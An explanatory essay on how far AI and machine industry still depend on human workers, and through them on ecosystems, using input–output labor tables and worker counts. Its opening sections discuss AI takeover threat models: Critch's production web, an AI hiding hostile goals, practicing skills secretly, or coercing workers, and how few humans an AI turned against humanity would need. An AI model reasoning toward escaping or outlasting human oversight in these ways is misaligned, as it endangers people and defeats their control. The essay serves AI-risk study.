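# How Far Machine Industry Still Depends on Human Workers, and Through Them on Living Ecosystems

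## The claim and the threshold it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computer chips, the data centers that house them, and the power stations, factories and mines that supply both. People run and repair almost all of this equipment, and they rely on the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the soils, waters and air they sustain) for food, much of their clean water and a livable climate. The equipment can work in harsher conditions than people can. A solar panel will work in a desert, in air that would poison a person, or beside a river with no fish in it.

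Some researchers who study AI risk conclude that environmental ruin would harm humans far more than machines. This claim, called the asymmetry here, matters because an economy run by machines might then have no practical reason to keep the Earth habitable. Whether it holds today depends on how many jobs in mines, chip factories and power stations still need a person. As long as machines need workers, they also depend on whatever feeds those workers.

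### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the asymmetry with a story about competing companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, software can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it negotiate and produce faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls the result a "production web", a group of firms that can operate without input from any firm outside it. For a while people get cheap goods from it. Later, less and less of what it does benefits them, and by then they cannot shut it down. Finally, the web depletes or destroys "resources critical to human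 survival but non-critical to machines", such as arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

Nobody in the story intends to kill anyone. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, retells it and explains the incentive. Once automated companies both make and buy everything the web needs, they gain nothing, as producers or as customers, by protecting human well-being. In the version in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), land earns more when used for solar panels and other machine infrastructure than for crops, so farming dwindles and people starve. In some regions, pollution also rises to levels that are toxic to humans but harmless to machines.

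In all three versions, robots and software take over the work before the farmland is lost. In Critch's first version, machines have replaced every human worker at most of the web's companies before the resources run down. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, robots overtake people in almost all remaining paid work before agriculture collapses. So the scenario describes what might happen once machines can survive a dead planet, and does not imply that today's machines could.

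Critch's list of industries in the web omits farming, which shows how much depends on that condition. The omission makes sense if the listed industries have no human workers to feed. As long as miners and electricians need food, farms supply mines and power stations about as surely as makers of drill bits do.

Machines use a few of the resources on Critch's list directly. Chip factories use millions of liters of ultrapure water a day, according to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026). *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) reports that 271 data centers in India consumed roughly 150 billion liters of water in 2024, from the same river basins that irrigate the country's farms. Gas-fired power stations consume oxygen. But the water and oxygen do not have to come from a living ecosystem. Desalinated seawater would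 work for cooling and, after purification, for rinsing silicon wafers. The present contest over water supports the first half of Critch's story, that machines and people can compete for a resource, but it does not show that machines need forests, soils or fisheries. If they do, it is because they depend on people who need those ecosystems.

### The counter-argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case against applying the asymmetry to today's machines is short:

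1. AI systems need working chips, electricity and buildings, and these wear out, so AI systems need the mines, factories and power stations that replace them.
2. Those mines, factories and power stations need human workers.
3. Human workers need food, water, breathable air and a tolerable climate, and living ecosystems supply or regulate all of these.
4. Therefore AI systems need living ecosystems for as long as premise 2 stays true.

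The conclusion is that a machine needs ecosystems because the people who build, supply and repair it do. This can be called indirect biosphere dependence.

All three premises are empirical, and in principle anyone could check them by visiting enough workplaces and farms. They differ in how long they are likely to last. The first would survive almost any change in technology. Future AI might run on unrecognizable hardware, and some of today's mines and factories could become unnecessary to it, but all equipment decays and has to come from somewhere. The third is a fact about human bodies. Stored food, greenhouses and filtered air can make people less dependent on the surrounding ecosystem, at a cost that rises with the number of people. The second premise is the least likely to last. It weakens each time a machine takes over a job from people, and the conclusion will no longer hold once none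 of the necessary jobs require them.

The argument shows only that AI systems need enough of the biosphere to keep the necessary workers alive, along with the farmers, doctors, truck drivers and others who support them. How much that is depends on how many people are needed. AI systems would depend heavily on the planet's health if they needed a hundred million people, but a few well-stocked shelters might be enough to sustain five thousand.

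The argument is also not a prediction of how any AI system would behave. A machine can wreck something it depends on, as people have done with fisheries, either through ignorance or because several competing systems each leave the upkeep to the others.

### Could an AI outlive its victims?

The research group AI Impacts made the most direct version of this case in a 2023 post. It was responding to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written the year before that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that humanity's defeat would not amount to victory for the AI. If everyone died tomorrow, no one would run the power stations or repair the countless parts that break in an electric grid. AI Impacts estimated that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, last about five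 to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few firms at each step, spread around the world. Much of the necessary skill exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it by apprenticeship. AI Impacts concluded that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI that depends on all this.

AI Impacts then considered several objections. One is that an AI might work out the missing skills for itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI would be staking its future on abilities it had never tried, and that good robot hands would not be enough, because most humans have good hands and still cannot do these jobs without long practice. The AI might practice first, but practice at making chips or running a grid is hard to hide, much harder than a hostile goal. It might also coerce or persuade the necessary workers, which AI Impacts considers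 difficult because so many people in so many places would have to cooperate. The argument would not apply to an AI that did not care about its own survival, though AI Impacts points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize the world.

The point about practice is probably the weakest now, because it depends on an AI having to rehearse in secret, whereas companies have strong commercial reasons to automate chip factories and power stations openly. A reader commenting on the post objects that an AI with such plans would obviously need a livable Earth for more than zero days, and that the post doesn't help answer the more interesting question of how many, because it never treats the obstacles as problems an AI would be working to solve. That objection seems right, since the post establishes that the dependence exists but not how long it would last.

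Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, reported a compatible result in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). A three-person team tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. The team concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI had the aim of extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the means to carry on without human support. Vermeer's reason for the last requirement differs from that of AI Impacts. The AI would have to keep working after society began to collapse in order to kill the last scattered survivors, so it could not cause extinction if it broke down along with society.

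Both analyses deal with deliberate killing, and AI Impacts considers a sudden version of it. A failing biosphere would presumably kill people over years. In that time, the owners of mines and factories could automate the jobs of workers they were losing, but shortages could also close those mines and factories one after another. Which happened faster would depend on how close industry was to full automation when the biosphere began to fail.

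### Where the threshold lies

The threshold is the point at which premise 2 stops being true because machine industry can maintain and reproduce itself without human labor, physical or mental. The closest thing to a standard definition comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed the "self-sufficient AI population" as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people use to mean very different things. The population consists of AI systems, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. It is self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely".

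This definition includes the entire physical apparatus, so a brilliant AI in a data center that human technicians look after does not qualify. It also concerns what is in place on the day humans vanish, rather than what the AI could have managed given time to prepare, so it tests deployment as well as capability. Cotra contrasts it on this second point with a definition from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which tests only capability. In Buterin's test, as ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* gives it in translation, all humans also vanish, but someone has loaded the AI into a robot body, and the AI passes if it could carry on civilization alone.

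The gap between what AI can do and what it has been deployed to do can be wide. In Cotra's example, AI could build and maintain power stations through robots, but people still do that work. If they all died, the AI might not be able to build and place enough robots before the grid failed. One reason people underestimate this gap is that software spreads by copying, and robots don't. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that even after a leap in what robots can do, somebody has to manufacture them. The asymmetry depends on deployment, because an AI that knows how to run a copper mine but has no machines there needs the miners as much as an AI that lacks that knowledge.

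Cotra does not expect the gap to last long, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate once they could. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Robots would be nearly everywhere, people would still do odd tasks here and there, and it would be unclear how replaceable those people were. Sending them all home would settle the question, but no one is likely to try it.

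### Four levels of independence

An industry may be "able to run without people" in one sense and far from it in another. Engineers met this problem when they considered factories in space. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA proposal for a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, covers automated maintenance and repair as well as manufacturing. For industry on Earth, four levels are worth separating.

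The lowest threshold is running until something breaks, which much present-day equipment can already do. Solar panels keep producing current and servers keep computing after the staff have left, as long as power and cooling hold out and no critical part fails. The GPU lifetimes that AI Impacts cites put an upper limit of some years on the chips, but a data center stops when any essential support fails, and the grid would probably fail before the chips do.

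Repair comes next, with machines finding the fault, reaching it, removing the broken part and fitting a spare. This is hard mostly because faults vary so much, occurring in awkward places and seldom taking quite the same form twice. A system that can repair itself may last for years, and one reply to the reposted version of the AI Impacts piece, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggests that enough automated industry might give an AI those years to learn what it lacks. But without manufacturing, repair can keep the system running only as long as its stock of spares lasts.

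Replacing worn-out equipment demands far more, because it requires the whole supply chain. Cotra's list for a system built on today's technology includes mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which project circuit patterns onto silicon), and constructing the buildings and power sources. Each of those steps uses machines that also wear out and have their own supply chains. The threshold lies at this third level, because an industry that can replace every part of itself without physical help or advice from humans can outlast the people who built it and no longer depends indirectly on the biosphere.

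Growing, the top level, means producing more than wears out. Cotra's definition requires this, since the copies must keep coming. Growth takes about the same skill as replacement, because an industry that can replace every machine it owns can also make an extra one, but it takes greater scale and more supplies. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast growth could be from the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Using 402 industries and production methods from 2017, it finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The estimate assumes full automation, so it doesn't show how near the threshold is. It does suggest that an industry able merely to sustain itself would soon grow large enough to crowd out farmland in the way Critch describes.

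Cotra notes that an expanding AI population would probably have to adapt to heating and pollution from its own industry. The asymmetry is therefore one of degree, since machines are hardier than humans but not immune to environmental damage.

### Milestones short of the threshold

Full self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and Cotra thinks weaker ones may matter more for policy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she discusses several with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. They disagree sharply about when AI will become fully self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's middle estimate is fifty. They agree that something less complete would come sooner. Cotra describes an AI population that supplies all the expertise itself but relies on a thousand people with no special training for physical work. Each person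 wears a camera and an earpiece, and the AI tells them what to pick up and where to put it.

Lee accepts the general idea but rejects the number, because too many necessary tasks are tied to particular places. If a vital material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine for the one percent of the work that robots cannot do, and the same goes for telephone poles, crawl spaces and logging sites all over the world. Lee guesses, with little confidence, that such a society would need tens of millions of people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions also sustain AI today, and neither figure comes from a count.

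These milestones matter to the counter-argument, which weakens as the workforce shrinks. Tens of millions of workers and the people who support them need as much farmland as a large country has, and reasonably predictable rain. A thousand people who follow instructions through an earpiece could live on stored food for many years. Industry could therefore come to depend indirectly on only a small fraction of today's ecosystems long before it reaches the threshold. Moving expertise into machines also weakens the counter-argument, even if the number of workers stays the same, because untrained workers are easier to replace than engineers with twenty years' experience.

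### Auditing the supply chain

In the conversation with Lee, Cotra asks for a map of everything that goes into producing AI, showing which tasks people do and which machines do, with a running total of how many people the system could lose without noticeable effect. Judging premise 2 means attempting something like that map, by auditing mining, chip fabrication and electricity supply in turn and asking who still works there, what they do that no machine does, and how long the place would run if they left. The count should include suppliers and the people who feed and house everyone else.

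One mistake is to measure dependence on people by counting robots, because industry can add machines without needing people any less. Cotra shows this with farming in a later post for Planned Obsolescence. Without tractors and harvesters, yields might fall by well over 90 percent, but without farmers they would fall by 100 percent, just as they would have a thousand years ago, because the equipment would sit unused in the fields. Cotra says the same of every major sector of the economy. That is slightly overstated for the first days or weeks, when a solar farm would keep delivering power to anyone still connected, but it is hard to fault over the lifetime of the equipment. Robot sales, or the share of tasks that machines perform, can therefore rise for decades while production still depends entirely on people.

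A single automated workplace can mislead in the same way. The World Economic Forum's *Human Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026) reports that fully autonomous production lines already run in car, electronics and semiconductor plants, though the rest of the report is a guide to preparing those industries' human workforces. Each line is only one section of a factory, and its parts, power and replacement motors come from other places where people work.

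The other error is to treat a remotely operated machine as unmanned, when a person is still doing the work from a distance. Binder observes that people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Even NASA's self-duplicating lunar factory was to be remotely controlled. Systems that look autonomous tend to depend on people too. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) lists the people who develop and maintain them and those who step in when they fail, such as the safety drivers in self-driving cars.

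Remote control separates the place where the machine works from the place where the operator lives, so a company could run a mine in a valley too poisoned to enter, provided its operators had a healthy city to go home to. Industry can therefore keep running despite local ruin well before it can do so despite global ruin. The operators still need food, and the audit has to include them along with whoever repairs the machine when it can't be fixed remotely.

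## Counting the workers behind mines, chips and electricity

Counting the people behind a machine requires deciding whom to include. A power station employs operators and electricians. Other people mined the copper for its transformers, built them and drove them to the site, and others taught the electricians to read. The point in this chain where a count stops is its boundary. For the question of whether machines could outlast people, a reasonable first boundary includes everyone whose work goes into a product or into anything used up in making it.

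The next step is to list the direct workers, who are on the payroll of the power station, mine or chip factory. Suppliers' workers are harder to count, because suppliers have suppliers of their own and the chain loops back on itself. Power stations buy machines and machine factories buy electricity, so tracing the chain firm by firm would never end.

### Input–output tables and embodied labor

Economists handle the loops with an input–output table, the record of purchases between industries that Binder used to estimate growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Input-output matrix* covers the whole American economy, from production through use by other industries to the final buyers. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output shows what it buys to make one dollar's worth of product. *Table 3.2.—Input Components by Industry* gives the US benchmark data for 1992, when a dollar's worth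 of metal ore took about 60 cents of supplies and 25 cents of pay for the mines' own workers. Coal took 41 cents of supplies and 31 cents of pay. Part of the money spent on supplies pays other people's wages, which a mine's payroll doesn't include.

With a recipe for every industry, a single formula gives the embodied labor of every product, meaning all the work needed to make it, including the work done by suppliers at every earlier stage:

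l(I − A)⁻¹

- l is a row of numbers, one for each industry, giving its direct workers per $1 million of output.
- A is the square table of recipes. Each column belongs to one industry, and the entries in it are the dollars of each product that the industry buys to make one dollar of its own.
- I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the dollar of product that reaches the final buyer.
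- (I − A)⁻¹ is the inverse of the difference between the two. Its entries give the total output that each industry must produce, at all stages together, to deliver one dollar of a given product.

Entries in the inverse can be larger than one. In *Table 4.—Commodity-by-Commodity*, an archived US table of such totals, delivering a dollar of livestock takes about $1.21 of livestock production, presumably because farmers buy animals from one another. Multiplying by l converts this output into the number of people needed to produce it.

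An economy with only two industries is small enough to work through by hand. A worker here means one person employed for a year.

| | Electricity | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bought per dollar of output | $0 | $0.10 |
| Machines bought per dollar of output | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Direct workers per $1 million of output | 1 | 3 |

Power stations need 1 worker of their own and $200,000 of machines to deliver $1 million of electricity. Making those machines takes another 0.6 of a worker. The machine factories buy $40,000 of machines and $20,000 of electricity, which take another 0.14 of a worker to produce, and the stage before that adds 0.04. The additions shrink quickly, and the total is about 1.79 workers.

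The formula gives the total in one step. According to the inverse, delivering $1 million of electricity requires producing about $1.026 million of electricity, because machine factories use some, and $0.256 million of machines. With 1 worker per $1 million of electricity and 3 per $1 million of machines, the total is 1.026 plus 0.769, or 1.79 workers. The same calculation for $1 million of machines gives 3.97 workers.

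If power stations ran with no workers, electricity would still embody about 0.77 of a worker per $1 million, or 43 percent of the original labor, all of it in machine factories. This estimate leaves out the extra machines the stations would have to buy to replace their workers. If those purchases raised their spending on machines from 20 to 30 cents per dollar, electricity would embody 1.17 workers per $1 million, and eliminating one power station job would save only about 0.6 of a worker overall.

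If the machine factories had no workers instead, machines would still embody 0.13 of a worker through the electricity they use. The total reaches zero only at the threshold, when every industry in the loop runs without people.

### What the American figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* applies this method to real industries, showing how many jobs $1 million of each industry's product supports, directly and through suppliers. The Bureau withdrew the tables on February 6, 2026, because some of the underlying data had the wrong figure for value added, roughly what an industry has left after paying its suppliers. It scheduled corrected tables for its next employment projections, which it released on August 27.

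The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* uses an earlier edition of the tables, from before the AI boom. The institute, an American think tank, also estimated "induced" jobs, which exist because workers spend their pay and governments spend the taxes on it. Its figures for the industries that matter most here, in jobs per $1 million of product, are:

| Industry | Direct workers | With suppliers | With induced jobs |
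|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.06 | 5.29 | 7.04 |
| Chips and other electronic components | 2.96 | 5.71 | 8.64 |
| Metal ore mining | 1.17 | 4.90 | 6.71 |
| Iron and steel mills | 0.81 | 5.82 | 8.29 |

When suppliers' workers are included, power companies' own staff make up only a fifth of the workers behind American electricity. Steelmakers' own staff make up about a seventh of the workers behind steel. A visitor could walk a long way through a modern steel mill without meeting anyone, because much of the work has moved elsewhere. Counting that work, steel takes slightly more labor per dollar than chips do.

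The Bureau's tables leave out the wear on buildings and machinery, even though wear is the reason AI systems need factories at all. The two-industry example avoids this problem by treating machines as something power stations buy continually, like fuel. The Economic Policy Institute corrects the totals above for this wear by estimating how much new equipment and construction each industry would need to replace what it uses up, then adding the workers who would supply it. It assumes that 40 percent of replacement spending goes to structures and 60 percent to equipment.

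The correction is rough, because the institute measures wear by the income that goes to an industry's owners, and some of that income is profit. This method gives companies that license out patents and trademarks almost 44 supplier jobs for every direct one. They own few machines that can wear out, so most of those jobs are probably an artifact of the method. The figures for profitable chip companies may also be inflated, though less so. The supplier figures are better evidence that most of the labor is outside the factory than of its exact share.

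### How many people work in these industries worldwide

American job tables also leave out workers in other countries. A chip sold in the United States may contain metal from one continent and have passed through factories on another. International trade supports around 465 million workers, more than half of them in Asia and the Pacific, according to International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates reported by UN News (2026). Most of these workers have nothing to do with AI, but the figure shows how many people a national count can miss.

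Mining has the least certain total. The figure usually attributed to the ILO is 21.4 million workers in 2025, but the source for it here is a company blog post, Farmonaut's *Mining “21.4 Million” ILO*, which is weak support for a world total. That figure can't include all miners, because the World Bank's *A new era of renewal in artisanal mining* (2025) estimates that at least 45 million people in 80 countries work directly in artisanal and small-scale mining, much of it done with simple tools. Adding the two figures could count some people twice.

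Chipmaking employs far fewer people. In *Global semiconductor talent shortage*, the consulting firm Deloitte put the industry's direct workforce at more than two million in 2021 and expected it to need another million skilled workers by 2030. The SEMI Foundation, the workforce arm of a chip-industry association, now puts the projected need at 2.6 million by that year.

Energy is the largest of the three. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 76 million energy workers in 2024, about 2 percent of the world's workforce. That includes people who build cars and make buildings more efficient, few of whom help keep data centers running. Generation, grids and storage employ 22.6 million of the total, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*, which reports on the same study. Fuel supply employs fewer people, but gas-fired and coal-fired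 power stations need those workers too. Coal miners may be counted in both the energy total and the mining total.

Taken at face value, the figures show about 46 million people working in mining, chips and electricity, excluding small-scale miners and most suppliers. Only part of what they produce goes to AI.

### Truckers, doctors, teachers and farmers

The total depends heavily on which workers each source counts, as World Bank figures for small-scale mining show best. The World Bank's *Better working conditions can improve safety and productivity* (2021) gives 44 million miners and at least 134 million people in supporting industries. A later World Bank page gives 45 million miners and a total of more than 225 million, which implies about 180 million in supporting work. The 2025 article gives 270 million people in related services and a total of 315 million. The estimate of supporting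 workers therefore doubled in four years, while the estimate of miners rose by perhaps a million. Different definitions are more likely to explain this than a rapid increase in hiring.

Estimates for chips vary just as much. iConnect007's *SIA, Oxford Economics Analyze Semiconductor Workforce in the United States* summarizes a study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby. The study found that $50 billion of federal incentives would create 280,000 permanent jobs, 42,000 of them in the chip industry itself. That is nearly six extra jobs for each direct one, while the Economic Policy Institute finds about two. An industry asking for subsidies has a reason to count more widely, but neither figure is plainly wrong, because no natural line separates the people behind a chip from everyone else.

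Truck drivers are the easiest workers to count because mines and factories pay for freight, so an input–output table already includes drivers among their suppliers. The IEA's energy employment totals are much narrower. The 2024 edition included the people who build power stations and manufacture energy equipment, but not those who make the steel for both or the staff of shops and restaurants in a new mining town.

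Doctors and farmers mostly enter the count when it includes what workers buy for themselves. The Economic Policy Institute does this with a single multiplier of 0.5, so that every 100 jobs at average pay support another 50. An economist could instead add households to the input-output table as one more industry, which buys food and medical care and sells labor. The formula stays the same, and the count for every chip then includes farmers.

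Teachers are harder to classify. Taxes pay for most of them, and the institute counts public employees according to the tax that each job brings in. If every school closed, a power company would be unaffected for years, but eventually it would have no new electricians. Who belongs in the count therefore depends partly on how long the machines are supposed to last. A mine might stop within days without drivers and within weeks without food deliveries, while the loss of its doctors would affect it slowly and the loss of teachers would take most of a generation to do so. Self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense has no end date, so any human workforce it replaces has to include the people who raise and train the next one.

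The same reasoning excludes induced jobs such as those of waiters and shop assistants, whose services workers like but could live without. Not every job that exists because of an industry is one the industry needs, and counts with the widest boundaries mix the two kinds most. The necessary workers' own consumption is more a question of food and water than of jobs.

### Why dollars are a poor measure of need

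Input–output tables measure flows in money, and prices can change without any change in the work. Chips are the extreme case. WSTS, the industry's data service, expects sales to rise 90 percent in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, with memory chips accounting for most of the increase (*Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026*, 2026). Deloitte's 2021 figures, two million workers and $550 billion of revenue, come to about 3.6 workers per $1 million. At that ratio, the 2026 forecast would imply 5.5 million chip workers, more than twice as many as the industry expects to need in 2030.

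Physical production has grown much more slowly than revenue. According to Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook*, chip revenue was on course to rise 22 percent in 2025, while shipments of silicon wafers rose an estimated 5.4 percent. Amtec's *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) reports from government data that American employment in chips and electronic components fell from a peak of about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in March 2026. If automation were measured by workers per dollar of revenue, price increases would account for much of its dramatic apparent progress in these years.

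Revenue is also used to decide how much of a shared industry to assign to AI. Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in about half of all chip revenue in 2026 but to number fewer than 20 million, out of about a trillion chips sold a year. (Deloitte gives this share as 0.2 percent, but its own numbers work out to 0.002 percent.) Dividing the world's two million chip workers by revenue assigns about a million to AI, while dividing them by number of chips assigns about forty. Forty is clearly too low, since an AI chip takes far more work than the chip in a toaster, but the million depends on prices that could halve in a year.

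Averages can also mislead, because a single industry in the table may make very different things. The standard US benchmark table puts all electricity generation and the grid into one sector. The economic modeling company IMPLAN found this too coarse and had an outside economist split it into eight kinds of generation plus transmission and distribution. Without such a split, a solar farm and a nuclear plant appear to need the same staff per dollar. The method also overstates how many people machines need, because the tables count accountants and advertising agencies among suppliers, and a chip factory could probably run for some time without an advertising agency.

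The formula can also understate how much depends on a few workers. It counts every worker equally, so losing a thousandth of the workforce looks like a small loss, but production can stop for lack of one cheap part. CMM Magazine's *2022 semiconductor industry outlook* describes how, during the chip shortage of the early 2020s, the lack of a chip costing less than a dollar could block the sale of a product worth tens of thousands. The article puts the car industry's lost sales in 2021 at more than $210 billion.

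People with rare skills can be just as critical. In the conversation with Cotra and Lee, Lee points to the thousands of people in Taiwan who each know the settings that keep a particular chipmaking machine working. They would barely show in a table of the world economy because their salaries are a tiny part of the cost of a data center. A count could be 99.99 percent complete and still omit these workers, whose absence would stop production.

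Counting all 45 million small-scale miners would overstate how many miners an AI system would need. They dig gemstones, salt and gravel as well as cobalt and copper, and many do so because rural areas offer little other paid work. Large mines with heavy machinery could produce some of the same output with far fewer people.

### The guess of tens of millions

These figures allow a rough check of Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. If AI chips make up half of the chip sales forecast for 2026, they would bring in about $755 billion. At the Economic Policy Institute's 5.71 workers per $1 million, suppliers included, making them would take the labor of about 4.3 million people. Recent price rises probably make that estimate too high, though suppliers in poorer countries often use more workers per dollar than American ones, which pushes the other way. Power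 and data-center construction would add more workers. Even so, it is hard to reach tens of millions by counting only AI's share of the work.

The guess works better as an estimate of how many people have to keep working for the supply to exist at all. A grid needs its line crews whether AI uses a hundredth of the power or all of it. The chip and electricity industries together employ almost 25 million people worldwide, not counting metal miners. Some of these workers serve places with no data centers and could stop work without affecting AI, but many others could not, because a power line that feeds a data center usually feeds a city as well.

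Automation would also affect the two counts differently. AI's share of the work falls a little each time a machine takes over a task anywhere in the chain, but the number of people who have to be present may barely change for years. This is because, as Lee said of remote mines, a site that needs one person for an occasional repair still needs one person.

Cotra wants to know the number because an AI system that turned against humanity would still need these workers. If a million were necessary, it would need the cooperation of a large society. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group acting willingly or under threat might be enough. Cotra proposes a map of AI production to track the number over time.

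Such a map could start from an input–output table, which already shows which industries supply which. It would also need quantities in tons, kilowatt-hours and hours of work, because a jump in memory prices could look like automation if the map measured only money. Finally, it would need the names of jobs. The ILO's *Powering the future* (2026) begins to list these for the minerals used in clean energy, many of which also go into electronics and power grids. For exploration and extraction alone, it lists jobs ranging from geologists and blasting engineers to maintenance technicians and truck drivers. It also lists automation engineers and data scientists, whom mines need because they have automated.

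The brief lists occupations without counting the people in them. For each occupation, a map would also need the number of workers, where they have to be, how long it takes to train a replacement, and how soon production stops if they leave. How soon production stops matters most for the threshold, and no table of annual purchases includes it. A maintenance crew that visits a substation once a year costs almost nothing per dollar of electricity, and the power may stay on for months after its last visit.

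## What those workers need from living ecosystems

A standard input–output table traces a chip back to wafers, electricity and quartz, but it does not trace the workers' labor any further. Economists treat labor as coming from outside the system of industries, and the food that workers buy as one of the economy's final products. A chip factory's employees buy bread with their wages, but the table does not link the bread, or the farm that supplied it, to the chips. An industry with thousands of employees can therefore seem to need nothing from soil or rain.

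### Adding households to the table

Adding households to the table as one more industry restores the link. Economists call this "closing" the table, and it is the option mentioned earlier for counting farmers. The new row lists the labor each industry buys from households, and the new column lists what households buy to supply that labor, such as food and housing.

In the two-industry economy used earlier, $1 million of electricity took 1.79 workers, counting those in the machine factories. Suppose that each worker eats $10,000 of food a year and that farms employ 10 people per $1 million of food. For simplicity, suppose also that farms buy nothing from other industries. Feeding 1.79 workers takes $17,900 of food, which takes about 0.18 of a farmer to grow. Farmers eat too, and adding their food and the farmers needed to grow it brings the totals to 1.99 workers and $19,900 of food for every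 $1 million of electricity, compared with no food in the open table.

Food makes up only 2 percent of the price of this electricity, but a low price doesn't show how much something is needed. A shortage of cheap chips, for example, held back car sales.

### Labor in energy and life-cycle accounts

The ecological economist Robert Costanza used a closed table in *Embodied Energy and Economic Valuation* (*Science*, 1980) to test whether a product's dollar value follows its embodied energy, meaning all the energy used at every stage of making it. To do this, he needed a figure for the energy behind labor.

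Robert Herendeen, an energy analyst at the University of Illinois, disputed the result, and he and Costanza then tested it together. *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (Costanza and Herendeen, 1984) added households and government to an 85-industry table. It used employees' pay to measure the labor each industry bought and personal spending to measure household consumption. In the 1967 data, embodied energy accounted for 39 percent of the variation in industries' dollar output when the calculation excluded labor, and 87 percent when it included labor.

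One of the critics' two objections was double counting. The standard table already treats a welder's lunch as a final product, so counting it as an input to the car as well includes it twice in the sum of all final products. The closed table avoids this by not treating household consumption as final output. The final output that remains is mostly investment and net exports, which came to 63 to 75 percent of the usual national total in the years studied.

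The other objection was that closing the table must produce the correlation automatically, because every industry then buys a large amount from the same supplier. Costanza and Herendeen tested this by replacing the real labor figures with invented ones. When they gave labor-intensive industries little labor and the others a lot, embodied energy accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation, so adding a large labor input doesn't guarantee the correlation. The method is useful here whether or not energy explains prices, but it measured only fossil, hydroelectric and nuclear energy and left out what soils and rainfall contributed.

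Labor is also largely missing from life-cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Rugani, Panasiuk and Benetto (2012), in *An input–output based framework to evaluate human labour in life cycle assessment*, observe that practitioners usually leave labor out without giving clear reasons. One reason given in the older literature is that labor's contribution is probably negligible, but Rocco (2016), in *Accounting for human labour in LCA*, points out that nobody had shown this with numbers.

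Rocco applied this method to Italy in 2010, adding an industry that buys household goods and produces working hours. Including labor raised the non-renewable energy needed to produce each euro of education by 30.5 percent. The increase was 1.0 percent for manufacturing, 0.1 percent for energy supply and 0.0 percent for mining. A second answer to the double-counting objection is that the economy's total stayed at 90,892 thousand tonnes of oil equivalent, because the method only reassigns energy from household consumption to the products that workers make.

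Mining's increase is zero partly because of the units. Coal, oil and gas enter the accounts through mining, so the sector's energy figure is so large that any addition looks tiny. The estimates also depend on the method. *Internalization of human labor in embodied energy analysis* (Rocco and Colombo, 2016) gives an increase of 5 to 15 percent for manufacturing in the same country and year. It also found that counting labor raised the energy attributed to washing dishes by 62 percent for hand washing and 35 percent for a dishwasher.

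Rocco's method attributes too little consumption to labor if the question is what workers need to survive. It divides household consumption according to time, so if a population spends a tenth of its hours working, the method attributes only a tenth of what it consumes to labor. But keeping the workforce alive takes all the food that workers and their children eat.

### Food, soils and pollinators

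Nearly all of that food comes from soil, which is itself partly alive. Bacteria and fungi break down dead matter and release the nutrients that the next crop takes up. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that soils support 95 percent of food production and that more than half of the world's soils are in poor condition, according to *World's soils deteriorating while solutions go unused* (2026). Land degradation already lowers crop yields in areas where 1.7 billion people live, according to FAO's *1.7 billion people experience lower crop yields due to land degradation* (2025).

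So far, rising yields have more than made up for this worldwide. According to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), cropland per person fell by about 20 percent between 2001 and 2023, while the value of farm production per hectare rose by more than 60 percent. Much of the long-run rise in yields comes from fertilizer, machinery and irrigation, so farms depend on the industry whose workers they feed, and a collapse in either would spread to the other.

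Pollinators matter more for the quality of the diet than for its calories. About three quarters of the leading food crops benefit from animal pollination to some degree, but in its global assessment IPBES, the UN-backed panel on biodiversity, attributed only 5 to 8 percent of crop production by volume directly to it. Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects for pollination. Without pollinators, workers could survive on grain and potatoes, but they would lose many of the fruits, nuts and vegetables that supply vitamins, and would need factory-made supplements.

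### Water and disease

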